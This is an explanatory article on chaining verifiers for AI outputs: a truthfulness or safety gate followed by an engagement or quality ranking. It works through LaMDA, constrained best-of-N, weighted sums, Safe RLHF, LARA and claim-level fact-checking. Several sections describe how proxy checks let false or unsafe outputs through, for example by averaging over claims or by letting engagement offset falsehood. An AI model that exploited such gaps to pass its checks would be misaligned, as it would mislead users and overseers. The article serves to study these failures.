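# Chaining verifiers: choosing the most engaging output among those that pass a truthfulness filter

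## What it means to chain verifiers

Chaining verifiers means choosing one of an AI system's candidate outputs in two steps. A first check discards the candidates that lack some required property, and a second score decides among the rest. Suppose someone asks an assistant how much of the brain people normally use. The assistant drafts eight answers, and a truthfulness verifier rejects three that repeat the myth that the figure is ten per cent. A second model scores the other five by predicting how likely a reader is to respond, and the assistant sends the one with the highest score. That answer may well be one that tells a good story rather than the one that states the facts most plainly.

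A second score is useful because truth determines very little about what to say. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Truthful AI* that a system can avoid making false statements by making no statements at all. Dull replies pass many other checks too. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue models of the same name, cites a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". The program scored 70% on a measure of whether replies make sense, higher than some large dialogue models.

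### Generators, verifiers and reward models

The generator is the program that writes the drafts, usually a large language model run with enough randomness that its drafts differ. A verifier, which some papers call a discriminator, is a model or program that scores or accepts another model's output. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) paired the two in a simple way. The paper fine-tuned one language model to write solutions and trained another to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, it drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. It labelled the training solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

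Verifiers work in different ways. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes hand-written rules, classifiers that output a correctness score, and language models that write a critique. Hand-written rules take a long time to write and can fail to match "120 minutes" with "2 hours". Some verifiers check only the final result, and others check every step. A truthfulness verifier for open conversation more or less has to be a model, since nobody can write rules for every factual claim that a user's prompt might elicit.

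A reward model is a verifier trained on human preferences. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until preferred outputs tend to score higher. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) collected such comparisons of plans for recovering from harm, then used the resulting model at test time to pick the top-scoring plan. An engagement model differs mainly in its training data, which consists of clicks, votes, return visits or conversation length instead of explicit choices.

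### Selecting with one score and with two

With a single verifier, the standard procedure is best-of-N:

1. Draw N outputs from the generator for the same prompt.
2. Score each output with the verifier.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

Constrained best-of-N adds a gate. A gate, or filter, is a verifier that accepts or rejects, usually by comparing its score with a threshold. The outputs it accepts, rightly or wrongly, form the accepted set, and a secondary score ranks them:

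1. Draw N outputs from the generator for the same prompt.
2. Score each with the gate and discard any output below the threshold.
3. If at least one output survives, compute the secondary score of each survivor and return the highest.
4. If none survives, return no answer.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, formalize the chain for a gate that checks safety. Here g(x, y) is the gate's score for output y on prompt x, b is the threshold, and r(x, y) is the secondary score. Among the N draws, the procedure keeps every output with g(x, y) ≥ b and returns the one with the largest r(x, y). Both scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for properties that the system cannot evaluate directly. The goal is the output with the highest true reward among those that are truly safe, but the chain returns the one with the highest estimated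 reward among those with high enough estimated safety. The outputs that pass can include false acceptances, which lack the property the gate checks.

Ranking and filtering need different properties from a score. Ranking needs only the right order among answers to one prompt, a point that *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes about best-of-N in general. A filter compares each score with a fixed cut-off, so the cut-off has to correspond to an answer being good enough. Pairwise comparisons can't establish such a cut-off. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of these comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data don't determine which score is good enough. If a developer picks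 a cut-off by eye for an ordinary reward model, passing it doesn't show that an answer is good enough.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix this by giving human labellers the option to reject every answer. They set the value of that option at zero, so a positive score means that an answer is better than rejection. The standard can shift with the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a creative piece but not in a factual answer. In their experiments, plain best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1, and a version that could decline to answer cut these failures by 70%. The method screens for acceptability to the labeller, which is not the same as truth.

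The chance that a gate rejects every draft depends on the prompt. If each draft independently passes with probability p, at least one of N passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, a formula that *RSRCC* (2026), a benchmark on changes in remote-sensing images, derives for its own filtering step. With p = 0.3 and eight drafts, the gate rejects all of them about 6% of the time. On a question where the generator nearly always repeats a popular misconception, p might be 0.02, and the gate then rejects all eight drafts 85% of the time. Generating a hundred drafts lowers that to 13%, but also gives the gate more chances to accept a false one. Rho and Lee suggest passing such questions to a human. A designer could also let the system send the best rejected draft, but then the gate no longer guarantees anything on the prompts where it matters most.

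### Truthful, honest, grounded, not misleading

People use "truthful" for several properties, and a filter for one can miss failures of the others. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An assistant that believes the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains is honest when it repeats the myth, but not truthful.

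They prefer standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty, partly because it is unclear what, if anything, a language model believes. A standard of honesty also has a loophole. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for stating some useful falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

People checking an output do not always know whether it is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A truthfulness filter with a probability threshold has much the same form. Evans and colleagues would let the threshold vary with context, and they note that a claim more than 50% likely to be true could still fail if the system stated it with far too much confidence.

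A response is grounded if a source supports it. *LaMDA* defines groundedness as the percentage of responses that authoritative external sources can support, counting only responses that make claims about the external world. "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it doesn't affect the percentage. A grounded response can still be false, for example if it faithfully cites an error in an outdated textbook. *LaMDA* acknowledges this, but argues that a source at least lets users judge how much to rely on the response.

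An answer can also mislead without containing anything false. "Only some regions of the brain are strongly active during any one task" is true, but a reader who sees only that sentence may come to believe the myth that people use just 10% of their brains. Evans and colleagues define broad truthfulness to include avoiding such answers, being clear, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They find that notion too vague for a precise standard and use "truthful" only in the narrow sense of avoiding false statements. A filter that checks only for narrow truthfulness would pass the sentence about brain regions.

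### What engagement measures can show

Engagement is countable user response, and it shows that people responded under particular conditions. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of answers from an online platform, notes that a vote count depends not only on the answer but also on exposure, traffic, the author's reputation, the recommendation algorithm and time. The study therefore ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and sorted them into four levels. Its controlled tests used 900 questions with one answer at each level. This holds the topic fixed, but two answers to one question can still differ in who wrote them and when. The paper describes the result as a relative measure of engagement, not a direct measurement of preference.

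A high engagement count is even weaker evidence of truth than of what people value. Evans and colleagues observe that some users do care about truth, but that checking a statement takes time and effort, while anyone can see at once whether it is witty or appealing. They add that quick reactions are plentiful and easy to collect, and that those of discerning people might carry some information about truth. A chain ranks drafts that no user has seen, so its secondary score only predicts engagement, which is itself an imperfect sign of what people value.

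### LaMDA, a chain with a safety gate

LaMDA is an early chain that its developers described in detail. Before any fine-tuning, the model used plain best-of-N: it sampled 16 candidate replies and returned the highest-scoring one, with a score based on the reply's likelihood and length. The fine-tuned version generated candidates, discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

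3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

The user received the top-scoring reply. Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that human raters would give the reply that label. Sensible replies make sense in context and do not contradict earlier ones. Specific replies are particular to the conversation. Interesting replies are likely to catch attention or arouse curiosity, or are unexpected, witty or insightful. The developers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well across their metrics, but a less sensible reply can still score higher. In an invented example, a reply with probabilities of 0.9 for sensible, 0.8 for specific and 0.2 for interesting scores 3.7, which ranks below a reply with 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, which scores 3.9.

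The same model wrote and judged the candidate replies. To judge a reply, the system appended the name of an attribute to it and computed the probability of the desired rating, so each judgment needed only a few extra tokens.

LaMDA's gate checked safety, not truthfulness. Crowdworkers supplied the safety labels by rating replies against objectives such as avoiding risks of harm and unfair bias. The secondary score didn't measure engagement either, because the developers aimed for interestingness, which they treated as distinct from the ability to draw a user into further interaction. The ranking did partly reflect accuracy, since the rating instructions in *LaMDA* told crowdworkers to count a factually wrong reply as not sensible. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a post on Google's research blog, also list common-sense mistakes as failures of sensibleness. But a wrong reply that raters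 did not recognise as wrong would have kept its score.

The developers handled groundedness separately, mainly by rewriting. The model drafted a reply, sent queries to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator), and revised the draft based on the results. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft claimed that she had inspired Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne did not hold her first solo exhibitions until the early 1970s. After two searches, the model replaced the claim with a sourced one, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. A filter would have discarded the whole draft. With the tools, sources supported 73.2% of the responses that made claims about the world.

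The improved system scored clearly higher on safety and quality than the model without fine-tuning. It combined filtering, ranking and further training on cleaner data, so the comparison does not show how much the filter itself contributed. The system also scored above crowdworkers on interestingness, though the developers considered them a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to be interesting. It remained well below the crowdworkers on safety and groundedness.

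A later case, from software engineering, used a stricter filter. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of Claude 4 describes the method behind its "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded code changes that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. With this method, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. ByteDance tried the same arrangement, with regression tests first and a language model as selector. These filters check whether code still works, and a test suite gives a definite pass or fail on the cases it covers. Most factual claims in conversation have no equivalent test.

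### Choosing answers, choosing data, computing rewards

In all of these cases, the chain selects an answer for the user and leaves the generator unchanged, so adjusting the threshold or removing the engagement model takes effect with the next answer.

Developers can also use a chain to choose training data. The LaMDA team ran its safety and quality verifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept 800,000, and fine-tuned the generator on those. V and colleagues describe a related technique, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers train only on generated reasoning that leads to correct solutions. Any mistakes the filter lets through become examples for the model to imitate, and they continue to affect its output after developers remove the filter.

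The chain can also compute a reward during training. Evans and colleagues describe a training loop in which the system generates text, receives a reward for it, and is updated towards text that earns more. A gate and a secondary score could together determine that reward. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that reward models are already used for selection, monitoring and this kind of optimisation. In best-of-N, by contrast, the reward model only reranks outputs and is not a training objective, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). This difference limits what results on selection can show about training. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests selection among finished answers and treats the consequences for training as an implication it did not measure. The theorems of Wachi and colleagues require N independent draws from a fixed generator,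 whereas training changes the generator at every update.

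## Rules for combining truthfulness with a second score

Constrained best-of-N is one of several ways to combine two scores. A developer could also add the scores, multiply them, use engagement only to break ties, or require only that falsehoods stay rare on average. These rules can choose different answers from the same set. Suppose a generator writes four answers to the question about how much of the brain people use. For each answer, the truthfulness verifier estimates the probability t that everything in it is true, and the engagement model estimates the probability e that the reader replies.

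| Answer | Truth t | Engagement e | Average of t and e | Product t × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.690 | 0.392 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.730 | 0.501 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.765 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.695 | 0.396 |

Answer A states the facts plainly, and answer D retells the ten-per-cent myth as a story. Each answer in the table is more engaging but less truthful than the one above it, so no answer beats another on both scores. Economists call such answers Pareto-optimal. Five common rules for choosing among them give the following results.

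| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gate then rank | Largest e among answers with t ≥ b | B if b = 0.9, C if b = 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | Largest w × t + (1 − w) × e | C if w = 0.5 |
| Product | Largest t × e | C |
| Strict priority | Largest t, with e used only to break ties | A |
| Limit on average violations | Largest average e, provided that the average of 0.9 − t over all prompts is at most 0 | Depends on the answers to other prompts |

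The choice of rule matters only when the scores conflict. If one answer is best on both scores and passes the truthfulness filter, every rule selects it. For example, *Harmony Harness* (2026), which describes a method for evolving the software around an AI agent, reports that on one benchmark, one version in the final generation was best on both objectives.

### The answer that no weighted sum chooses

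The weight w on truthfulness determines how much extra engagement makes up for a given loss of truthfulness. D beats C when 0.40w + 0.99(1 − w) is greater than 0.85w + 0.90(1 − w), which happens when w is below 1/6. A beats C when w is above 50/63, or about 0.79. So D has the highest weighted sum when w is below 1/6, C has the highest between the two thresholds, and A has the highest above 50/63.

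A weighted sum of truth and engagement never picks B, because B beats A only when the truth weight is below 0.68 and beats C only when it is above 0.85. Choosing between A and C by a fair coin toss would give an average truth of 0.915 and an average engagement of 0.65, both higher than B's scores, so the coin toss has a higher weighted sum than B at any weight. That sum is the average of the sums for A and C, so at least one of them must also have a higher sum than B.

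On a graph of truth against engagement, B lies below the straight line joining A and C. *Divide and Learn* (2026), a paper on optimisation with several objectives, states more generally that a weighted sum can find only the Pareto-optimal points that lie on the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points.

A developer who wants every answer to score at least 0.9 for truth could still have good reason to want B. The coin toss does better on average, but half the time it selects C, which scores below 0.9.

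Other formulas can select B without a gate. *Harmony Harness* uses the weighted Tchebycheff rule, which picks the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal is 1 for both scores and shortfalls in truth are multiplied by five, the largest shortfalls are 0.60 for A (in engagement), 0.45 for B (in both scores), 0.75 for C (in truth), and 3.00 for D (in truth), so B wins. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, grant that such formulas can express more preferences than a weighted sum, but object that people find it hard to write their preferences in this form.

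### Scales and products

A weighted sum also depends on the scale of the scores. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons produce scores whose differences are log-odds, which stretch out the differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A probability of 0.90 becomes 2.2, and one of 0.99 becomes 4.6. If a developer converts the scores in the table to log-odds and adds them with equal weights, A gets 3.49, B 2.51, C 3.93 and D 4.19. The myth now wins, even though each separate score still ranks the answers in the same order. Strict priority doesn't have this problem, and neither does a gate, as long as the developer converts the threshold too.

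*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with helpfulness and harmlessness. People prefer one response to a reference answer 90% of the time on each property. They prefer another response to the reference 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The two responses have the same total log-odds, even though the second loses to the reference more often than not on one property.

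Wang and colleagues argue that the goal should be a response that is good on both properties. If judgments of the two properties are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities: 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one. They compute it from two reward models, r₁ and r₂, as

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ).

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities, and each rʳᵉᶠ is the score of a response that counts as good enough. Adding logarithms ranks responses in the same order as multiplying probabilities. The harmlessness reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the helpfulness reference was the 85th percentile score among 64 sampled responses. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on this score improved more on both properties together than one trained on a plain sum. They did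 not test the score for selecting truthful answers.

The independence assumption applies to judgments of a single response. Helpfulness and harmfulness can still be correlated across responses, but the assumption fails if a judge's impression of one property affects the verdict on the other. For example, a confident tone could raise both the truth score and the engagement score, and their product would then no longer be the probability that the response is judged both true and engaging.

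A product also lets engagement partly make up for falsehood. D has a slightly larger product than A, so if the generator had drafted only those two, the product rule would have sent D, the myth. Raising truth to a power α gives it more influence, but no power makes the rule choose B, because B beats A only if α is below 4.3 and beats C only if α is above 7.2. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper that uses an objective of this form, likewise notes that the objective cannot reach some Pareto-optimal solutions.

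### Strict priority, tolerances and thresholds

Under strict priority, the engagement score only breaks ties in truthfulness. Verifiers that output fine-grained scores almost never produce exact ties, so the engagement model would hardly ever affect the choice, and the system would be effectively best-of-N on truthfulness alone.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies the same ordering to agents that learn by trial and error. Its algorithms look for behaviour that maximises a first reward and, among all the behaviour that does so, maximises a second. The paper gives Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of a task that a single reward can't easily capture, since it might sometimes encourage the agent to put a less important law first.

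In practice, their method needs a small tolerance. It keeps every action whose estimated value is within that tolerance of the best, then compares those actions on the next reward. Among the four answers, a tolerance of 0.05 on truth keeps only A. A tolerance of 0.08 also keeps B, which then wins on engagement, and 0.15 also keeps C. Small losses can add up over a sequence of decisions. For one family of their algorithms, Skalse and colleagues prove that the long-run loss on the first reward is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each future step. With γ = 0.9, this bound is ten times the tolerance.

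A tolerance is relative to the best candidate available, whereas a gate has a fixed threshold. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a traveller who may accept a route up to 20% slower than the fastest one, or may insist on arriving within 30 minutes. If the best draft on a hard question has a truth score of 0.30, a tolerance of 0.08 still produces an answer, while a gate at 0.9 rejects every draft. With a tolerance, the developer need not know in advance how much safety is attainable, which Skalse and colleagues count as an advantage. When the score measures truthfulness, however, a user may receive the best of a bad set of drafts with no sign that anything is wrong.

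Tercan and Prabhu study a rule that combines strict priority with a threshold. It caps each truth score t at a threshold b, ranks answers by the capped score min(t, b), and breaks ties by engagement. With b = 0.9, A and B both count as 0.9, so they tie for first place and B wins on engagement. The rule makes the same choice as a gate whenever at least one answer passes. If none passes, it returns the most truthful answer, whereas constrained best-of-N returns nothing.

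### Limits on the average

A gate checks each answer separately, while a limit on average violations applies to all the answers the system sends, taken together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes an influential version of the average limit, Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harmfulness below a threshold.

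Applied to truth, each answer's violation is 0.9 − t, which is positive when the truth score is below 0.9 and negative when it is above. C's violation is 0.05. If the system also answers an easy question with a truth score of 0.99, that answer's violation is −0.09, and the two together meet the limit. Six such answers are enough to offset D's violation of 0.50. A gate at 0.9 would reject C and D however well the system answered everything else. The fair coin toss between A and C also meets the average limit, with higher engagement than B.

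Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average harm score was within the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. They then replaced each harm score c with max(c, 0), so that a very safe response counted as zero and couldn't offset an unsafe one, and the number of unsafe responses fell. Applying the same change to truthfulness gives A and B a violation of 0, C one of 0.05 and D one of 0.50. Requiring the average violation to be zero has the same effect as a gate at 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses a different weakness by providing a probabilistic guarantee that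 the trained model meets the limit. But the limit in Safe RLHF applies to expected harm, so a guarantee that a model meets it does not cover each individual response.

### Calibrating a penalty

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply an average limit at inference time, without retraining the generator. Their method, LARA, turns the limit into a penalty. If r(x, y) is the helpfulness score of response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) is its harm score, the combined score is

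r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y).

The penalty weight λ is zero or more, and developers often set such weights by hand. LARA calculates it instead:

1. Collect a small set of prompts and draw several responses to each from the unchanged generator.
2. Score every response for helpfulness and harm.
3. For a trial value of λ, estimate the average harm of the responses that the combined score would favour.
4. Raise λ if the average is above the limit and lower it if the average is below, until the two match.
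5. Use the combined score, with that λ, to rank responses in best-of-N.

The search is quick because raising λ never raises the average harm. The proof considers a system that picks responses at random, with probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)) / β),

where π is the generator's own probability for the response and β controls how far the system may depart from the generator. For such a system, the best λ minimises a convex function whose slope is the limit minus the average harm. The slope is zero where the average harm equals the limit. If the system already meets the limit with no penalty, λ stays at zero.

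In the example, with engagement as r and 0.9 − t as c, D has the highest combined score when λ is below 0.2, C when λ is between 0.2 and about 3.85, and A above that. These switching points are equivalent to the earlier ones, because the penalised score is equivalent to a weighted sum with w = λ / (1 + λ). Calibration gives the developer a reason to choose one weight over another, but no weight leads to B being chosen.

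Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on helpfulness and safety, not truthfulness, using two generators with about 3 billion parameters each. The proof assumes random sampling, but best-of-N takes the top response, so they checked the calibration directly. Values of λ below the calibrated one broke the safety limit, while higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calibrated value for the Llama generator was 0.6.

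It is less clear how much a user would notice the difference. Specialised reward models rated the calibrated system as a better compromise than one with no penalty or one with λ = 2, but GPT-4o-mini, a general language model used as a judge, gave all three similar ratings. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the judge combined helpfulness and harmlessness into one measure of quality, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. This is plausible, but the evidence of a benefit still depends on the specialised models' ratings. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that a λ calibrated on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts users send.

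### Equal votes

With many verifiers, choosing a weight or threshold for each becomes laborious. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, give every verifier one vote. They prompt ordinary language models to check one aspect of an answer, such as its mathematics, logic or factual accuracy, and to reply only true or false. An answer's score is the share of verifiers that approve it:

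score(y) = (1/m) × (v₁(y) + v₂(y) + … + vₘ(y)),

where m is the number of verifiers and each v is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The system returns the answer with the most approvals. Votes also avoid a problem with scale, since reward models trained on different data produce scores that aren't comparable.

Lifshitz and colleagues built 20 such verifiers from two inexpensive models and used a validation set to choose a subset for each subject. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on a competition mathematics benchmark. Voting raised accuracy from 52.7% to 69%, while selection with a single reward model levelled off at about 61%. With 16 answers per problem from GPT-4o, however, the reward model did better on the same benchmark, reaching 80.7% compared with 76.3% for voting. All their tests measured correctness.

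Equal voting among m verifiers is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1/m, so high engagement can still compensate for low truthfulness. For example, one verifier might approve answers with a truth score of at least 0.9, while three others approve answers with engagement scores of at least 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, respectively. A gets one vote, B and C get two each, and D wins with three, although the only truthfulness verifier rejected it. Adding more engagement verifiers would further reduce the truthfulness verifier's share of the vote. A rule that required every verifier's approval would act as a series of gates.

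Lifshitz and colleagues acknowledge that their votes don't account for how confident or relevant a verifier is. In one of their examples, a verifier for unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem contained no units to convert.

### When the order of checks matters

Two filters with fixed thresholds accept the same answers in either order. For example, if one requires a truth score of at least 0.9 and the other a safety score of at least 0.8, an answer must pass both, whichever runs first.

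Steps that keep the top k answers behave differently, because whether an answer survives depends on the others. If the system keeps the two most truthful answers and sends the more engaging of them, it sends B. If it keeps the two most engaging answers and sends the more truthful of them, it sends C. A gate at 0.9 followed by a step that keeps the two most engaging answers leaves A and B. In the reverse order, the engagement step keeps C and D, and the gate then rejects both, so the system has no answer to send.

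If the filter keeps the k most truthful answers, adding an answer too dull to be sent can also change which one is sent. Suppose a fifth answer has a truth score of 0.95 and an engagement score of 0.10. It pushes B out of the two most truthful, so the system sends A. With a gate at 0.9, the fifth answer passes, but the system still sends B.

The order of the steps also matters if one of them changes the text. LaMDA, for example, rewrote its drafts after searching for sources. A filter that runs before such a rewrite doesn't check the text the user reads.

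Even with fixed gates, the order of the checks affects how much compute they use. Suppose check A uses c₁ units of compute per answer and passes a share p₁ of answers, while check B uses c₂ and passes p₂. Running A first uses c₁ + p₁ × c₂ units per answer on average, which is less than running B first when c₁ / (1 − p₁) is smaller than c₂ / (1 − p₂). The check that uses the least compute per rejected answer should therefore go first. For example, a format check that uses 1 unit and passes 90% of answers should come before a web search that uses 100 units and passes 40%. The saving is modest in this case, with an average of 91 units per answer instead of 100.4.

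### Filtering and ranking for the same property

Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, measured the efficiency and accuracy of such a chain for computer programs. They sampled 128 programs per problem, removed some with a quick check, and ranked the rest with a reward model trained to predict whether a program would pass all its tests. Both steps were designed to select for correctness.

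The quickest filters hardly helped. Checking for syntax errors removed about 1% of programs on average. Running ten tests removed at least 90% of the programs for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program for those problems from 64 candidates.

| Method | Correct choices | Programs processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6.3% | 23 |
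| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 66 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

Most of the gain came from the filter. After ten tests, choosing the most common program did almost as well as using the reward model, and on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, it scored higher (92.5% against 90.1%). The reward model tended to overrate programs that looked right but contained a small mistake, such as using Python's `/` (ordinary division) instead of `//` (whole-number division). Running the programs exposed these mistakes immediately.

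*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reasoning about images. At each step of an argument, the system drafts three continuations, and three copies of one model score each draft for logic, relevance and agreement with the image. A draft passes if its average score is above 0.6 and its scores differ little after an adjustment that moves them towards one another. The system continues with the passing draft that has the highest average. On about 15% of steps no draft passes, and the system uses the one with the best balance of high scores and agreement among the scores.

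Sinha and colleagues then removed the ranking and the filter in turn. Choosing at random among accepted drafts lowered accuracy by 1.17 to 2.17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Ranking every draft without filtering lowered it by only 0.26 to 1.08 points.

The difference probably comes from how much new information each filter supplied. In *VERDICT*, the filter and the ranking used the same three judges, so ranking already put most bad drafts near the bottom. In the study by Orlanski and colleagues, the filter ran the programs, which the reward model could not do. An engagement model is not trained to detect falsehood, so a truthfulness filter before it is closer to the programming case. Neither experiment tested that arrangement, because in both, the second step also selected for correctness.

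### The case for a gate and the case for weights

The main argument for a gate is that engagement can't compensate for falsehood. With equal weights, a gain of 0.10 in engagement offsets a loss of 0.10 in truth. A gate at 0.9 rejects D however engaging it is. With a gate, the developer also doesn't have to decide how many extra replies would justify one more false answer, which is hard to judge. Tercan and Prabhu point out that weights work well when all the objectives share a unit, such as money, but that most objectives don't.

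A developer who can say how many lost replies do as much harm as one false answer has a good argument for weights. If that number is L and the truth scores are accurate probabilities, the expected value of an answer is e − L × (1 − t), which is a weighted sum. At L = 2 the best choice is C, and at L = 5 it is A. A gate doesn't follow this calculation because it ignores differences in truth score above its threshold. If A and C were the only drafts and C's engagement were 0.41, a gate at 0.8 would still choose C, giving up 0.13 in truth for 0.01 in engagement.

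With a gate, a small scoring error near the threshold can also change whether an output passes. At a threshold of 0.9, B passes with 0.91, but an error that lowered its truth score by 0.02 would remove it. The best threshold can vary a great deal between tasks. In *VERDICT*, a confidence threshold of 0.6 worked best on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, which tests spatial reasoning, lowering the threshold until it rejected almost nothing raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%.

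Developers can make a threshold less arbitrary by measuring what share of the responses that pass it are acceptable. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes maximising one score while requiring the others only to be good enough. It grouped responses by harmlessness score, on a scale from −36 to 0, and found that about 90% of those scoring above −12 were harmless. A developer who wants that rate can set the threshold at −12, though it will still separate responses with nearly identical scores, such as −12.1 and −11.9.

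A chain can also combine a gate with a weighted sum, as LaMDA did with its safety gate and weighted ranking. A truth gate at 0.8 would exclude D whatever the weights, and a weighted sum of truth and engagement could then decide among A, B and C. The developer could set the gate low enough to reject only answers that nobody should send, and leave finer differences in truth to the weights. A gate at 0.9 followed by equal weights selects B, because the gate removes C.

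## What a truthfulness filter lets through

The truth score t in the earlier examples was a single number. For an answer several paragraphs long, a verifier has to judge each claim separately and combine the judgments into that number, and it can make mistakes at every stage.

### From claims to a verdict

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for checking long answers, which covers the first three steps below. A filter adds the last two.

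1. Split the answer into short claims, each of which can be true or false.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the judgments into one score.
5. Accept the answer if the score reaches the threshold.

*FactCorrector* (2026) gives the standard formula for step 4, known as factual precision:

precision = number of supported claims / number of claims.

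A claim counts as supported only if a passage in the chosen source, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results, clearly backs it. The formula therefore treats a claim missing from the source the same as one the source contradicts.

Suppose an answer about the brain includes the sentence "It uses about 20% of the body's energy, and most of it is active over a day." The verifier splits this into two claims and replaces each "it" with "the brain", since a search for the original words would find little. Checking claims this way takes a lot of computation. By Zheng and colleagues' count, SAFE, a 2024 checker, can need 13 calls to models and search engines for one claim: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, ten to write and run five searches, and one for the verdict.

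Splitting an answer into claims is also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues compared the claims that several checkers extracted with those in FaStFact-Bench, a human-annotated benchmark. On a measure that penalises both missing and extra claims, SAFE scored 57% and FActScore, the 2023 checker that established this approach, scored 31%. The checkers seemed to extract too many small or repeated claims. If a checker counts one true statement three times, a false statement elsewhere in the answer has less effect on the average.

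### One false claim among many true ones

Even if a filter judges every claim correctly, it can pass an answer with a serious error when it averages over the claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims about the brain. Nine are true, and the tenth is that people use only ten per cent of it. The answer's precision is 0.9, so it passes a filter with a threshold of 0.9. An answer with 30 claims could contain three falsehoods and still pass.

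Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They generated answers to 6,733 questions, then had a language model falsify the most important fact in each answer while changing as little else as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer began by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The falsified answers scored only about 5–7% lower on FActScore than the originals. A drop of roughly this size is expected from falsifying one claim, because the answers contained between 22 and 29 claims on average.

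Giving important claims more weight makes the score more sensitive to errors in them. *MAD-Fact* (2025) divides the total weight of the true claims by the total weight of all claims. If the claim about ten per cent has a weight of 5 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the answer scores 9/14, or 0.64, and fails. Wanner and colleagues also propose a rule that flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. Both methods require a judgment about which claims matter. Wanner and colleagues used a language model to make it, and an error in a claim that the model rates as unimportant would still get through.

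The strictest rule is to reject an answer if any claim fails, which can leave very few answers to choose from. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models judge long answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. Only 21% of the answers had no unsupported sentences.

### How often current verifiers accept unsupported claims

Zheng and colleagues report the share of unsupported claims that each verifier wrongly labelled as supported. The VeriFastScore test set resembles the training data of both VeriFastScore and EAVer, while FaStFact-Bench was new to EAVer.

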